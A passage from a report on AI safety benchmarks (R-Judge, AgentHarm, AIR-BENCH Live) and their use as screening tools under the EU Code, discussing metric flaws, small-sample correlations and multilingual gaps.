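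Wang and colleagues also found that giving the same answer every time can outscore some real models on the R-Judge benchmark. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and judges whether each one is unsafe. The main metric is the F-score, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" finds every unsafe record with a precision of 52.7%, so its F-score is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although each could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy would have been only 0.5.

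AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much they complete. Refusals and failed attempts both count as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the safest score among 18 models, 0.89. It may have refused most of the tasks, or it may have been unable to do them. If it was unable, the safe score would not last once the model was upgraded, so a developer should report refusals and failures separately.

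Small samples can mislead here as well. With seven models, the researchers found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. They ran each model only once per benchmark and treat all their analyses as exploratory, so the changing rankings are better established than any single correlation.

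### Benchmark suites as a first screen

Benchmark suites are cheap, quick and easy to repeat, so they suit the lighter tests that the Code requires during development.

Benchmark suites also seem to identify extreme cases. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five benchmarks of harmful answers on 13 open models. The safest and least safe models kept their places on every benchmark, but the rankings of fine-tuned models changed considerably. On *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark with updated prompts, Mistral Large scored 0.17 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.89, a gap wide enough to be worth investigating. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 0.48 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.52, which is too small a difference to choose between them on safety grounds.

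A screen for the EU should also include prompts in languages other than English. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, most models did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.12 lower. A developer that screened only in English could miss a weakness that affects most of its European users.

The developer should decide beforehand which results it will investigate. For example, it might investigate if the gap between groups in a realistic hiring test grows by more than 3 points from one version to the next. If the gap rose from 2 to 8 points, the developer could ask the firms that build hiring tools on its model for their results by group. If several found the same pattern, the developer would have good reason to add large-scale discrimination to its list of systemic risks and write a scenario for it. The developer should also run new tests for the four specified risks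 when the model's general capability rises, even if every bias and reliability score has improved.

A good result should not end the investigation. Prandi and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for a "portfolio of evidence", including red-teaming and monitoring of models in use. For instance, their six benchmarks contain only 17 questions relevant to biological risk, so even if a model scores perfectly on all six, the AI Office should expect its developer to submit tests designed for that risk.
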